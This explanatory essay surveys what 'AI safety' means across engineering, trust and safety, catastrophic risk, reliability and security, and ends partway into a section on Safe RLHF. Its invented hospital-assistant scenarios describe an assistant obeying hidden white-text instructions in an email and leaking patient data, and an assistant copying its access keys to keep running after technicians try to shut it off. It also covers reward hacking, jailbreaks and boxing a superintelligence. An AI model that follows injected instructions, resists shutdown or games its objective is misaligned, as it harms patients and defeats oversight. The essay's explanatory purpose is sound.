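# What "safety" means in AI: catastrophic risk, content moderation, product harm, reliability and security

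## What does "safe" mean, and who uses the word about AI?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The phrase covers at least five kinds of work. Some researchers use it for preventing catastrophes, such as an epidemic engineered with a model's help. Online companies use it for keeping abusive and dangerous content away from users. Manufacturers and regulators use it for making products that do not injure people, engineers often use it for making systems dependable, and many writers include defence against attackers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a research topic part of the field. They propose including any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

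### The engineering definition

The word is much older than the AI debate, and engineers give it a fairly exact meaning: freedom from unacceptable risk. The wording in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies publish for people who draft technical standards, is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Harm here means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be, and in the simplest version one multiplies the two:

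risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

*On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies the definition to AI almost unchanged, as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI.

ISO/IEC split the likelihood of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose a hospital connects a general-purpose AI chatbot to its medicine-ordering system. A doctor tells it what a patient needs, and it reads the record, works out the dose and places the order. If it places 2,000 orders a day (exposure) and gets one dose in 10,000 wrong (the event), it makes one wrong order every five days. If pharmacists catch 19 out of 20 of those (avoidance), a wrong dose reaches a patient about once in a hundred days. These errors vary enormously in severity, but the rate counts a double dose of a mild laxative the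 same as a tenfold dose of insulin.

This arithmetic does not settle whether the assistant is safe, because "safe" on its own does not specify which harm is meant, who is protected, or what level of risk is accepted. The public tends to hear the word as protection from every hazard, which no product offers. ISO/IEC therefore advise writers of standards to avoid the adjective and name the objective, as in "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

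The engineering tradition covers a fairly narrow range of harms. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe its core concerns as death, bodily injury, severe psychological damage, and damage to property and the environment. Discrimination and the erosion of democracy were peripheral at most. The tradition's method can be applied to other harms, however. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, works through a hazard in which a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates its severity as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", meaning between one in a thousand and one in ten.

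The people at risk are often not the people who benefit. On the ward, doctors save time while patients bear the risk, some more than others. ISO/IEC ask drafters to consider "vulnerable consumers", whose age, literacy or health puts them at greater risk. Habli wants the affected people, or representatives they trust, to help decide what is acceptable. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* observes that asking "for whom" may look irrelevant to someone worried about the end of humanity but is central for people who study discrimination in automated hiring and welfare.

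ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk a society accepts in a given context, based on its current values, with cost and usefulness among the considerations. That level should be reviewed when better technology makes lower risk affordable. A product that lets through one wrong dose in a hundred days might therefore be a clear improvement over hospital doctors who let one through every week, but unacceptable if a rival product lets one through every ten years. However, Habli warns that clinicians' past performance may be a poor benchmark for new or unforeseen situations.

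This scheme is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because likelihood depends on where and how people use a system. A maker of self-driving cars can state the roads and weather for which a car is fit, but a general-purpose model has no such boundary, and Khlaaf argues that it has too many applications for evaluating its risk to be tractable. The hospital knows its own application but, as Habli points out, such a buyer often cannot see enough of the model or its training data to estimate likelihood. Attackers create a separate difficulty, and *The Notion of Security Risk* rejects probability as a measure of security risk. A flaw that would garble one order in a million by chance becomes a much larger risk once somebody learns to trigger it at will.

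### Five senses of the word

The people who work on AI safety differ in the harm they fear and in where they expect it to come from.

| Sense | Harm feared | Source of the harm | Who does the work | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Mass death, collapse of critical systems, loss of control | A very capable model that people misuse, or that acts against their intentions | AI developers, government institutes, specialist researchers | The model gives no real help towards mass harm, and people can still correct or stop it |
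| Trust and safety | Abuse, exploitation, fraud, content that encourages self-harm | Users of a service, and now also the text and images a model produces | Policy, moderation, fraud and engineering teams in online companies | Little harmful content reaches users, and staff find and limit abuse |
| Product safety | Injury to people, damage to property | The product's design, in foreseeable use and misuse | Manufacturers, standards bodies, regulators | The remaining danger is acceptable in foreseeable use |
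| Reliability | Failure at the task, with whatever follows from it | Faults, and conditions the designers did not plan for | Engineers and testers | The system does what its specification requires, consistently |
| Security | Theft, tampering, hijacking, loss of service | A deliberate attacker | Security teams | Attacks fail, or do little damage |

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually use "safety" in the catastrophic sense. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study that classifies AI research by topic, describes the dominant definition in these companies' safety frameworks as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. Aligning a system means making it pursue what its developers or users intend.

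The term "trust and safety" comes from online platforms. The field's professional association, TSPA, counts content moderators, fraud specialists and the staff who handle law enforcement requests among its practitioners. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) found that the term has no single definition. In much testing of language models, "safety" has a closely related meaning. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least three uses in the literature it reviewed: whether content is hateful or otherwise harmful, whether a user can trick a model into producing such content, and whether a model with access to tools can be led to commit fraud or leak private data.

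The meaning of "safety" also changes when the word is combined with others. According to Electropedia, the official online vocabulary of electrical engineering, it shifts gradually in "product safety" and completely in "functional safety" or "safety belt". Reliability is defined more narrowly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as consistently performing an intended function under the conditions the system was designed for, but still treats unreliability as one of the risks that AI safety must cover.

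Security is the hardest to place. For Khlaaf, safety means protecting the world from the system, and security means protecting the system from the world. Deliberate misuse doesn't fit neatly under either definition. Bengio and colleagues count it under safety, defining a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through either misuse or malfunction. Habli classifies harm by intent and treats malicious harm as a security event, and *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, also puts misuse under security. The network equipment company Cisco (2025) complained that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently, and it proposed its own definitions.

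### One assistant, five ways to fail

The hospital's assistant runs on a frontier model whose developer has trained it to refuse some requests. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, which gives it broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. They then train it further on examples of good answers and reward the outputs that people judge best, which for dangerous requests are refusals. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but users can sometimes get round it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Bengio and colleagues report that rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps still works at times.

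The hospital, however, has also connected the model to email and patient records and given it the power to place orders. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls safety "a system property" because unsafe behaviour can emerge from the tools and memory around a well-aligned model. If the hospital commissioned five tests, one for each sense of "safe", the assistant could pass any four and fail the fifth. Because the case is invented, it cannot show how often the results would disagree.

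Once in a few thousand orders, the assistant confuses micrograms with milligrams and gets the dose wrong. The ordering software blocks any dose above a fixed ceiling and a pharmacist checks the rest, so almost no wrong doses reach a patient. Because the remaining risk is tolerable, the assistant fails only on reliability.

With perfect arithmetic, the assistant would follow the hospital's specification every time, ordering the standard adult dose unless the record contains a reason not to. But that dose is dangerous for some frail patients who arrive with incomplete records. The assistant would pass the reliability test and still injure people, which is a failure of product safety. Khlaaf treats the possibility that a system can meet its specification and still do harm as the core of safety engineering, and it is why engineers need additional safety requirements. For example, a self-driving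 car must get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply.

The hospital also lets patients chat with the assistant on their phones. A sixteen-year-old asks about ways to self-harm, and the assistant gives advice. Every medicine order that day was correct and no attacker was involved, but a trust and safety reviewer would fail the system. The different meanings of safety are harder to separate in this case than in the others. A product safety assessor who looked only at medicine ordering would pass the assistant, but a stricter one would consider a distressed teenager on a ward a foreseeable user and fail it too.

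In the security failure, an email contains instructions in white text on a white background, which staff cannot see. The assistant, which reads the inbox for laboratory results, follows them and sends the ward's patient list to an outside address. Nobody is injured and no offensive content appears. A reliability test built from ordinary hospital emails would have missed the flaw, because those emails do not contain such instructions.

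Catastrophic risk can arise in two ways. In the first, a laboratory technician with a valid login asks the assistant how to make a dangerous pathogen and gets correct help. The request is in dry technical language, so a filter for abusive content lets it through. Reliability makes this worse, since an accurate protocol is more dangerous than a garbled one. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The second way needs no malicious person. The hospital's technicians try to switch the assistant off, and it copies its access keys elsewhere and keeps placing orders, all of them correct. Researchers who study loss of control worry about the same behaviour in a far more capable system with much wider access, though a single case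 in one hospital would not be a catastrophe.

### Equivocation

Equivocation is an argument that uses one word in two senses and works only if nobody notices the change. For example, a salesperson might tell the hospital that the assistant is safe because its model passed the developer's safety evaluation, that safe equipment belongs on a ward, and that the assistant therefore belongs on a ward. In the first claim "safe" means that the model refused to help with pathogens, and in the second it means that equipment will not injure patients, so both claims can be true while the conclusion is false.

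Real versions of the salesperson's mistake are usually less blatant. Khlaaf accuses AI builders of making it when they equate safety with a system doing what it was intended to do, since the intended behavior may itself hurt people. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* gives a smaller example from Kiswahili. The language can have a well-made "safety" resource that doesn't test for hate speech, self-harm content or jailbreaks, so a reader who concludes from it that somebody has evaluated "Kiswahili safety" has made the same mistake.

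## How did "AI safety" come to cover so many things?

The salesperson's argument works because people attached the word "safety" to AI several times, with different dangers in mind. Some were thinking of machines smarter than any human, and others of clumsy robots. The phrase "trust and safety" came from online marketplaces and originally had nothing to do with AI.

### Superintelligence and the first uses of the phrase

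The fear of very capable machines is older than the phrase "AI safety". Tech Policy Press traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people. In 1965 I. J. Good described how this could happen through an "intelligence explosion". He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outperformed humans at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

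Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Its mission was to build safe advanced AI, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with originating AI safety as a school of thought.

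The label "AI safety" may have come from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) dates it to 2010, when Yampolskiy began to write of "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", or "AI Safety" for short. (The co-author appears to be Microsoft's spelling checker.) Until then the usual names had been "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI". Yampolskiy claims only to know of no earlier use in a peer-reviewed publication, and a footnote mentions a 1995 engineering journal article titled "Safe AI—is this possible?"

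The early papers on AI safety were clearly about AI that could improve itself. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy challenged scientists to build systems that could prove they were safe even while repeatedly improving themselves. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), which Yampolskiy wrote with Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute, restricts the subject to AI at roughly human level or above. Yampolskiy and Fox argued that a machine smarter than its makers could get round any rule they gave it, and that threats and rewards would not influence a machine that nobody could overpower. In their view, unless its goals specifically provided for human wellbeing, it would outcompete people for the matter and energy they need to live. They therefore wanted AI to have goals that help humanity and that survive self-improvement, preferably with a mathematical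 proof.

Until then, Yampolskiy and Fox suggested keeping such a machine in sealed hardware and asking it only "safe questions", though they considered even this a stopgap. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which takes three years to test, and asks the machine which to test first. The reply can be as short as one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would mean a three-year delay.

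The "engineering" in these titles was meant seriously. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, looked for groundwork in the testing of conventional autonomous systems. MIRI (2014) quoted a 2010 US Air Force report, which said the Air Force could certify only relatively low levels of autonomy because it lacked suitable verification methods.

### Accidents in machine learning

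In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley applied the phrase to much more ordinary problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) covered accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. The researchers thought people could discuss accidents productively without bringing up superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Their running example was an office-cleaning robot.

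| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking what people really want costs too much to do often | Has to guess whether a stray phone is rubbish |
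| Safe exploration | Trial and error does damage during learning | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those of its training | Uses office habits on a factory floor |

None of these is easy to fix, even in an office. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the present state and the starting state:

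penalty = d(present state, starting state)

But a robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make. A better version compares the result of the robot's current plan with what would happen if it did nothing, which excludes changes that would occur anyway. But doing nothing can also cause harm, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Another idea is to limit the robot's empowerment, a measure of influence based on how much information its possible actions carry about what happens next. This measure can understate the robot's impact. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not.

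Amodei and colleagues remarked in passing that the public discussion often called this work "AI safety". They supported research on privacy, security and fairness but treated it as separate. They also connected their work to the older worry, since a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective has the cleaning robot's fault on a larger scale. They expected their five problems to matter more as systems became more capable and autonomous. People who feared extinction could now work on the same research question as people who wanted a better robot. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* credits the 2016 paper with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda, which led to work on alignment, constraining harmful behaviour and making models' inner workings understandable.

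Safety engineers did not necessarily accept this use of the word "safety". In *AI and safety*, a 2018 message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin objected that the features then called "AI safety" had no stated connection to injury or damage. Ladkin suspected that people were talking about reliability and repeating a confusion between the two that specialists had been pointing out for three decades. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), by Raji and Dobbe, matched three of the original paper's five problems with real cases and looked for what the original definitions had missed.

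### From online auctions to chatbots

"Trust and safety" has a separate history. In *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, Cryst, Grossman and colleagues found an early use in a 1999 press release from the auction site eBay announcing a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". The program included customer support and access to escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's money. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team to spot fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among users and between users and eBay, and "safety" meant the safety of users.

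TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* dates the term "trust and safety" to between 1999 and 2010, and says early teams dealt with fraud, spam, trolling and malicious software. Social media then brought much more user-generated content, and the teams began to write the rules for it as well as remove what broke them. As Cryst and colleagues point out, a messaging app that delivers a threat against somebody's family is working as its makers intended. The harm these teams deal with is therefore not an accident in the 2016 sense.

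The chatbots that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022 made these traditions hard to keep apart. On a social network, users write the abuse and the company decides whether to leave it up, but with a chatbot, the company's own model writes it. The same training gets a model to refuse both a racist joke and instructions for growing a pathogen, and the same jailbreak may defeat both refusals. It was natural for a company to call all of this "safety". We can only infer how far chatbots caused the vocabularies to merge, and the merging had begun earlier. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's 2016 timeline of AI failures already included a Twitter chatbot that became abusive, a content filter that let through unsuitable material, and image-tagging software that labelled Black people as gorillas. They also held that a safety mechanism must be able to resist malicious people to count as one. But they presented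 the everyday failures as warnings, and predicted that with general AI "hurt feelings will be the least of our concerns".

In March 2024, Albergotti (2024) reported in the news article *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that the term covered concerns ranging from human extinction to complaints that image generators were not diverse enough. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans were different projects and needed different names.

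### The Bletchley summit

The British government had by then used the term about as widely as anyone. In November 2023 it held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and a week earlier it published a discussion paper for the participants. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023) grouped the dangers of the most capable models under three headings:

- **Societal harms:** damage to the information environment, disruption of the labour market, and bias and unfair representation.
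- **Misuse:** help with dangerous science, cyberattacks, and disinformation and influence campaigns.
- **Loss of control:** people might hand over more and more decisions to AI, among other routes.

The reviewers came from several camps and included Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper with five others, and John McDermid, who has written with Habli about the safety of AI systems in engineering terms.

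The paper stated that it did not represent government policy, and the summit's planned scope was narrower than the paper's. In its introduction for participants, the UK government said that the meeting would concentrate on misuse and loss of control, but that it did not wish to minimise wider societal risks. The wider risks came up anyway. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes "AI safety and societal diffusion" among four categories of risk that participants discussed. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with explicit deepfakes.

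### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli offer the fullest account of how the meaning of "AI safety" grew. They borrow the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed in 2016 that concepts to do with harm tend to widen over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression among children, aimed at somebody weaker. The term then crept vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended act, and horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour and new settings, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating somebody online.

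To show that "safety" has crept too, Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the tradition behind the engineering definition. They chose it because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of that tradition, because international standards for electronic systems and for cars build on its definition, and because that definition is clear enough to measure later uses against.

They find two main horizontal additions. One is systemic injustice, such as discrimination in hiring or the erosion of democracy. They cite the Bletchley discussion paper and the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed, which counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had asked the government for such an "expansive" definition in 2023. The other addition is existential risk, which in their view goes beyond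 physical harm because it includes humanity losing the ability to shape its own future.

The vertical change concerns mental health. Safety science considered only severe damage, but researchers now propose to test language models for their effect on users' emotional wellbeing, and to count offensive language and sexual content as safety failures. Fearnley and Habli attribute this partly to the technology. Chatbots can imitate intimacy, and recommendation systems can encourage compulsive use. The effects may be mild for most people but serious for vulnerable ones.

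They decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall. One benefit is that people who assess a system have reason to look at harms they would once have ignored, and at how those harms interact. A broader term can also improve safety cases, which are structured arguments by developers that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When "safe" might refer to many harms, developers have to specify which ones their argument covers, how they have reduced them and for whom.

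Using "safety" so broadly causes problems first for the field itself. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency for workplace safety also had to prevent discrimination and deal with the aftermath of layoffs. Meanwhile, some people who work on safe AI want nothing to do with the movements behind the concern about extinction, such as effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept becomes "operationally meaningless". They also worry that it becomes less clear who is responsible for a problem like unfair algorithms, and that blurred definitions make safetywashing easier, because a developer can present a general improvement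 in a model as progress on safety.

### One concept that grew, or several that met?

Fearnley and Habli's account depends heavily on taking safety science as its starting point. Their reasons for choosing it show that it makes a good yardstick, but not that the people who first said "AI safety" had it in mind. In the papers of 2011 and 2012, those people were plainly thinking of superintelligence. Fearnley and Habli's examples of existential risk entering the concept date from 2020 and later, when that use of the phrase was at least eight years old. A rival reading is that, rather than one concept creeping, several groups had their own reasons for saying "safety" and their uses converged.

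For existential risk, the documents favour the rival reading, because it was a new meaning of "safety" but the original meaning, or close to it, of "AI safety". Fearnley and Habli half concede this in a footnote, which says they are also tracking the shift from safety in general to AI safety in particular. The 2012 paper uses "AI safety research" for work on confining a superintelligent agent, and this is evidence for the rival reading whether or not Yampolskiy coined the phrase, as he claims. Trust and safety fits the rival reading too, since eBay's staff were protecting buyers from fraud and didn't need safety science to do it.

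The groups were never completely separate, though. Yampolskiy deliberately borrowed the engineers' vocabulary, and MIRI sought out their methods. This may explain why people disagree about whether the term "AI safety" has become broader or narrower. Yudkowsky thinks it has become too broad. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a decade of talk about extinction has narrowed it and pushed safety engineers aside.

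The evidence for creep is better in the case of fairness. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described fairness as a worthy subject separate from AI safety. In 2023, the discussion paper for an AI Safety Summit had a heading for bias, along with one for disruption of the labour market. A research agenda and a government briefing have different purposes, and two documents are too few to establish general usage, but "AI safety" does seem to have expanded to include a subject it once left out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini welcome that breadth.

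The milder psychological harms are harder to place. Cryst and colleagues included hate speech, harassment and self-harm among the priorities for their journal on platform abuse, so tests that penalize a language model for offensive language may simply reflect concerns carried over from platforms. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is not on their list. It is the most plausible case, among the vertical changes that Fearnley and Habli describe, of a threshold that has really come down.

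## What does "safe" mean in machine learning research?

Researchers who want an algorithm to learn safe behaviour have to define "safe" mathematically, and their definitions are precise but guarantee less than the word suggests. Some definitions limit the average harm a system may cause. Others require its output to stay correct when an attacker tampers with the input or when conditions differ from those in training.

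### A budget for harm

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. For example, a robot might learn to deliver medicines around a hospital. At each moment it is in some state (its position, the people nearby), takes an action and receives a number called the reward, say one point per delivery. Its policy is the rule that links states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. That goal discourages the robot from hitting people only if collisions slow it down.

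Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures whatever the designers want to limit, such as damage from collisions. The usual formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) The problem is to

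maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, R(π) is its expected total reward over an episode, such as one delivery round, C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Both totals usually give later events slightly less weight. A designer can also set several costs, each with its own limit.

Expected cost is risk as engineers define it, likelihood times severity, added up over everything the cost function counts, and d is the tolerable level. But here the limit also affects which policy an optimiser chooses. If taking risks earns reward, the best policy will usually take as much risk as d allows. Altman's results show that it may even have to choose between actions at random to reach the limit exactly. The robot might take a crowded shortcut on some rounds and an empty corridor on others, in whatever proportion brings average damage up to d.

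Ordinary learning algorithms have no place for a limit, so researchers often convert it into a price. This is the Lagrangian method:

1. Pick a starting price λ (the Lagrange multiplier) for each unit of cost.
2. Replace the reward with reward − λ × cost, and train the policy on that in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the policy's average cost.
4. Set the new λ to the old λ + β × (average cost − d), but never below zero. The number β controls the size of the step.
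5. Return to step 2, and stop when the policy and the price settle.

Suppose the damage limit d is 0.1, the penalty weight λ is 1 and the step size β is 2. If the robot causes average damage of 0.4 per round, λ rises to 1.6 and risky shortcuts become less attractive. If damage then drops to 0.05, λ falls to 1.5. A final λ above zero means that the limit is constraining the robot, and a high one means that the robot gives up a lot of reward to avoid damage. A designer could instead fix λ in advance, but Kushwaha and colleagues point out that this takes tuning and doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the limit.

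### Safe at the end or safe throughout

The Lagrangian method is designed to produce a final policy that respects the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that the policies used during training will, because the penalty for damage rises only after the robot has done too much. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common result in which the penalty increases too late and then overshoots, so the policy swings between breaking the limit and excessive caution. Breaking the limit during training hardly matters in a simulator, but it can injure people if the robot is learning in a corridor full of patients.

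Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm from 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It changes the robot's behaviour only a little at a time, and corrects any update that it predicts would cost too much. Its guarantee, as Kushwaha and colleagues give it, contains an error term:

C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

δ caps how far the new policy may depart from the old one, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later events count less. ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from the new policy's choice of action. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε as small as 0.001, the error term is 1.4, fourteen times a limit of 0.1. That is a worst case, and Kushwaha and colleagues report that the algorithm kept policies safe throughout training on control tasks. With numbers like these, the experiments are better evidence of safety than the theorem.

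A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any it predicts to be unsafe. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, one shield prevented every violation during training on the tasks its designers tried. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that even approximate filters could greatly reduce or eliminate violations during training while matching or beating constrained methods. However, a shield needs a model of what each action will do, a set of states that somebody has already found safe, or a person watching.

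### A disaster within budget

Suppose the hospital sets d at 0.1 units of damage per round. The trained robot completes 999 of 1,000 rounds without damage and runs into a patient in the other, which counts as 50 units. The expected damage is 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 per round, half the limit, so the policy counts as safe. If training continued, the Lagrangian method would lower the penalty on damage. The robot could hit two patients in 1,000 rounds and still comply. The expected damage would also be the same for a robot that scuffs the wall on every round and does 0.05 units of damage each time.

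*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the expected-cost formulation often insufficient where somebody has to bound the probability of a catastrophic failure before deployment. Researchers have several stricter measures, and they disagree about this robot:

| What must stay at or below 0.1 | Value for the robot | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage per round | 0.05 | Safe |
| The damage that 99% of rounds do not exceed | 0 | Safe |
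| Average damage in the worst 1% of rounds | 5 | Unsafe |
| Average damage in the worst 0.1% of rounds | 50 | Unsafe |
| Damage in any single round | 50 | Unsafe |

The second measure is value at risk, which *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* uses. The robot passes because the accident happens in fewer than one round in a hundred, and it would still pass if the damage were 50 million. A designer can fix this by requiring 99.95% instead of 99%, but has to know roughly how rare the accident is to choose that figure. The third and fourth rows show conditional value at risk, which *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as the expected value of the worst share of outcomes. This measure accounts for severity, and for this robot it exceeds 0.1 whenever the share is smaller than half.

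All of these measures depend on observing accidents. If the hospital tests the robot for 1,000 rounds, the chance that no collision occurs is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%, and in that case every row of the table would be zero. The hospital would need about 3,000 rounds for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

### Adversarial robustness

The robot's accidents happen by chance. Research on adversarial robustness assumes that somebody is trying to cause the error. A classifier f is robust on an image x with the correct label y if

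f(x + p) = y for every perturbation p within a bound b

A common version of the test uses pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker may change each colour value in a picture by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is usually too little for a person to care about.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for such tests because researchers kept overestimating how robust their models were. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy on untouched pictures all 186 specially trained models from that leaderboard had lost in exchange for robustness. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 test labels 93.6% of untouched pictures correctly, and 75.28% of pictures under attack. The best ordinary model labels 99.5% of untouched pictures correctly, so the robust model makes about thirteen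 times as many mistakes on them.

Part of that gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel found that the 98 robust models on this test lost an average of 12 percentage points against the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points against ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. That is still a large loss for a hospital that reads scans on a closed network. If nobody can tamper with the images, the robust classifier would probably do its patients more harm than the ordinary one.

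The definition covers every perturbation within the bound, but the leaderboard score covers only those its attacks found, so a stronger attack could lower the 75.28%. The bound also only roughly captures "changes that shouldn't matter". *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people score only about 90% on attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer match their labels. Conversely, a sticker on a road sign shouldn't change how the sign is classified, but the definition doesn't cover it because it changes a few pixels by far more than 8. For language models, it is hard even to state a bound, because an attacker can reword a request however they like.

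### Distributional shift

A system can encounter unfamiliar inputs even when nobody is attacking it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines distributional shift as a difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Some kinds of case may become more or less common, as when a clinic starts to see more children. The correct answer for a given input may also change, as when a new guideline alters the right dose for the same patient.

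In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether a limit that a policy respects in training still holds after such a change. The policy recommended insulin doses and meals for simulated diabetes patients, and the cost rose with dangerous blood sugar and with too many interventions. For each diabetes type and age group, they trained eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms on one patient, then tested the resulting policies on nine others whose bodies absorbed and responded to insulin differently. They judged the policies by standard clinical measures rather than the training cost, which makes the experiment better evidence about harm.

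The goals included keeping blood sugar within the target range more than 80% of the time and a risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both goals on the training patient but missed both on the new patients. The eighth did badly on all of them. One of the seven, a Lagrangian algorithm called PPO-Lag, fell from 85.29% of the time in range to 75.20%, which is nearly two and a half more hours a day outside it. Its risk index rose from 4.07 to 6.23. Training on one patient is a harsh test, and a developer with more varied data would probably see a smaller drop. But the result shows that whether a policy satisfies a constraint depends on the population it is tested on.

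Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that forecasts each patient's blood sugar and discourages recommendations that look dangerous. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, PPO-Lag's time in range rose by 14 percentage points, to 93%. For type 2 patients without pumps, it rose by only 4 points, and their blood sugar swung more widely. The shield has its own theorem, which shows that if the forecast is unlikely to overestimate blood sugar by more than a set margin, any recommendation the shield permits is equally unlikely to cause a dangerous low. The guarantee now depends on the forecast, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate it.

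Newer kinds of model have the same problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine large models for spreadsheet-like data. All of them got worse under shift, though the largest drop was twenty times the smallest. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared three fairly small language models with a stronger reference model. The smaller models lost 44% of comparisons when the prompts came from a different period, and 88% when they came from different user groups or regions. Worse answers are not necessarily harmful, and neither experiment measured harm.

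### Safe RLHF

In 2023 researchers extended the constrained formulation from robots to chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the stage of chatbot training that rewards the answers people prefer. A separate model learns those preferences from people's comparisons of answers, and its predictions serve as the reward. If a single reward covers everything, the people comparing answers have to weigh helpfulness against harm each time. For a question about becoming a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

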